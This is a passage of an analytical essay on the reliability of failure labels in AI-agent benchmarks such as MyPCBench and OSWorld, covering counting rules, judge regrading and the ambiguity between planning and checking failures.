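| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Claude Code | each failed run | no |

MyPCBench counts failures by criterion, so a run that misses nine criteria can add nine to the total, while a run that misses one adds only one. An earlier version of Jang and colleagues' project page allowed up to five labels per failed criterion and listed 578 skipped applications and 532 premature stops. The paper allows one label per failed criterion and lists 323 skipped applications and 354 premature stops, reversing the order of the two most common types. The models and data also changed between versions, so the new rule may not be the only reason.

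Mistakes in grading also lead to mistakes in the labels. Jang and colleagues based their labels on the judge's explanations of why each criterion had failed. Sonnet 4.6's partial score later rose from 65.4% to 78.5% with no change in its average number of steps. If this was a regrading of the same runs, the model regained more than a third of the credit it had lost, and some of the original labels describe failures that no longer count as failures under the new grading.

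Some failure labels describe a symptom rather than a cause. Hu and colleagues include running out of steps among their root causes, although an agent usually runs out because of something that happened earlier. They labelled the run with 96 consecutive waits as a misreading of the terminal, but it ended when the steps ran out, so another reader could reasonably have chosen that label. Hu and colleagues published how often annotators agreed that a run had passed, but not how often they agreed on why one had failed.

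Dong and colleagues' rule for repeated actions is also hard to apply. Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent can't come up with an alternative, but as a checking failure if it has a workable plan and doesn't notice that an action had no effect. A reader has to infer which of these happened from what the agent wrote. Counting the 20 runs labelled as planning loops as checking failures instead would cut planning from 35% to 19% of genuine failures and raise checking from 39% to 56%, with execution unchanged at 14%.

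The low share of failures attributed to execution is therefore more reliable than the split between planning and checking. Hu and colleagues also found a low share for execution, 19.1%, using different tasks and annotators. But 83% of their restart cases came from three smaller models, so their percentages probably describe weaker agents better than they describe GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence of why an agent failed than labels assigned by reading its runs. Giving GPT-5 clearer instructions raised by 12 percentage points the share of OSWorld tasks it completed in all three runs. Unclear instructions must therefore have contributed to some of its failures, even if a reader would have labelled those failures planning errors.
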